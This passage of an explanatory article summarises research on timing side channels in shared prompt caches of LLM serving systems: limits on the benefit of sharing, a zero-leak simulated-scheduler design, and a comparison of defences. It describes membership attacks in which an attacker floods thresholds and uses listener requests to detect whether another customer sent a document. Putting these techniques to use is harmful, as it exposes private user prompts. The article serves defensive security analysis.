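The proof replaces the shared text with random text, one account at a time. Each replacement can change what the customer sees by at most ε, because the customer could detect a larger change. After k replacements, nobody shares the text any more, so all the benefit of sharing it is gone.

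If three other accounts have sent a document and the provider allows a leakage of 0.01, a customer can save at most 10 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.3 seconds on average. If 100 accounts have sent it, the formula allows ten seconds, so it no longer limits the saving. The theorem therefore does not rule out sharing a cached text among thousands of people, which could save each of them time while revealing little about any one account.

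That doesn't mean anyone knows how to build such a system. One idea is to share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. With ten equally likely thresholds, a single guess would give an attacker an advantage of about 0.1. But the attacker can send the text from enough accounts to reach the threshold, then use listeners to detect a hit when the victim sends it. This attack requires knowing when the victim sends requests.

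### A cache that leaks nothing

When ε is zero, the formula gives zero gain for every customer, but the provider can still save work. Sun and Xiao describe a design in which the engine runs alongside a simulated scheduler that treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss. The engine skips the cached work but releases all responses, bills and error messages at the times the simulation sets.

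Suppose a full step takes 156 milliseconds and reusing cached work on another customer's text saves 68 of them. The GPU finishes after 88 milliseconds, but the provider holds the responses and the next step until the full 156 have passed. No customer gets an answer sooner, including those whose requests are queued behind the one that used the cache. The provider can save electricity during the pause or use the GPU for its own work, as long as that work never delays a customer.

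The proof covers a single copy of the model and requires that:

- every real step finishes within the time set for the simulated one;
- a customer's output depends only on that customer's own tokens and random seed, which vLLM 0.26 can't ensure;
- the server releases responses at exactly the right time;
- other customers' behaviour doesn't give the text away in some other way, for example through the length of their answers.

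The timing is difficult to get right in practice. GPUs run slightly faster after a pause, so a pause caused by a hit can speed up later steps. In a small test that allowed 2% extra time per step, an attacker still had an advantage of 0.55. Allowing 5% removed the signal in one run but not in a repeat with different calibration.

The provider also loses time because it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. It has to add a little time to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. If the uncertainty is 1% of a 156-millisecond step, the engine loses about 1.6 milliseconds each time. After 44 such steps, or about seven seconds, it has lost as much time as one 1,024-token hit saves. Across the researchers' range of uncertainties, reaching that point takes between 0.4 and 50 seconds. The design therefore suits a provider that cares more about saving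 electricity than about serving as many customers as possible.

### How far the limit reaches

The theorem on benefits covers any way of scheduling, caching or delaying requests, but not every model. Sun and Xiao assume that a step's duration depends on the number and position of its tokens, not their content. That assumption is false for mixture-of-experts models, although the listener attack worked on one in their tests.

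The theorem on the loss from uncertainty is narrower. It assumes that the engine always has enough prompts waiting to fill its steps and keeps them in their usual order, so it does not cover schedulers that reorder requests. A provider that can predict durations exactly would lose less.

Rate limits also matter because if a customer sends far more requests than an attacker can, it might benefit from sharing a cache without exposing anyone to attacks from ordinary accounts. The researchers leave open whether a provider could arrange this.

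These results mainly concern membership. A defence that prevents membership tests also prevents reconstruction, at least when the attacker is choosing among candidates of equal length. But a defence can make it impractical to recover an unknown prompt and still reveal that somebody used a known one.

### Different meanings of "secure"

The guarantees differ mainly in what an attacker is allowed to observe.

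| Work | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CacheSolidarity | Hits on text that already has a flag | The first reuse by another customer, and the first block |
| Mirage | Recovery of an unpredictable secret through many guesses | The first guess from each account, and effects on other requests |
| Isonomy | The timing of each request's own first token | Effects on other requests, unless a test shows that customers can't notice them |
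| *Where the Savings Go* | Everything that rate-limited customers receive | Customers above the rate limit |

Mirage isn't secure by the standard in the last row, because an account's first guess can reveal a known document. The listener attack should also work after Mirage starts adding delays, although Sun and Xiao didn't test this. The listeners contain random text, so they don't continue the sensitive prefix and shouldn't trigger the delays. Mirage's defenders could reply that it was built to stop reconstruction, where a single guess is almost useless.

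Isonomy also fails that standard if the attacker's listeners share a server with the guess. The standard covers the worst case, including an idle server where every saved millisecond is visible, while Isonomy relies on evidence that customers of large services don't face such conditions. The two papers, both by the same two researchers, are compatible. Isonomy does benefit customers by shortening queues, but on a large service that benefit may be too spread out for anyone to trace to a particular text.

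For providers that need firm isolation, Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another. An app or reseller would have to pass on a key for each group. If a provider shares a cache between groups, Sun and Xiao say it should make this optional and tell customers that it leaks. Isonomy is another choice for operators of large services, but they would have to repeat the load test whenever they change how they route or schedule requests.
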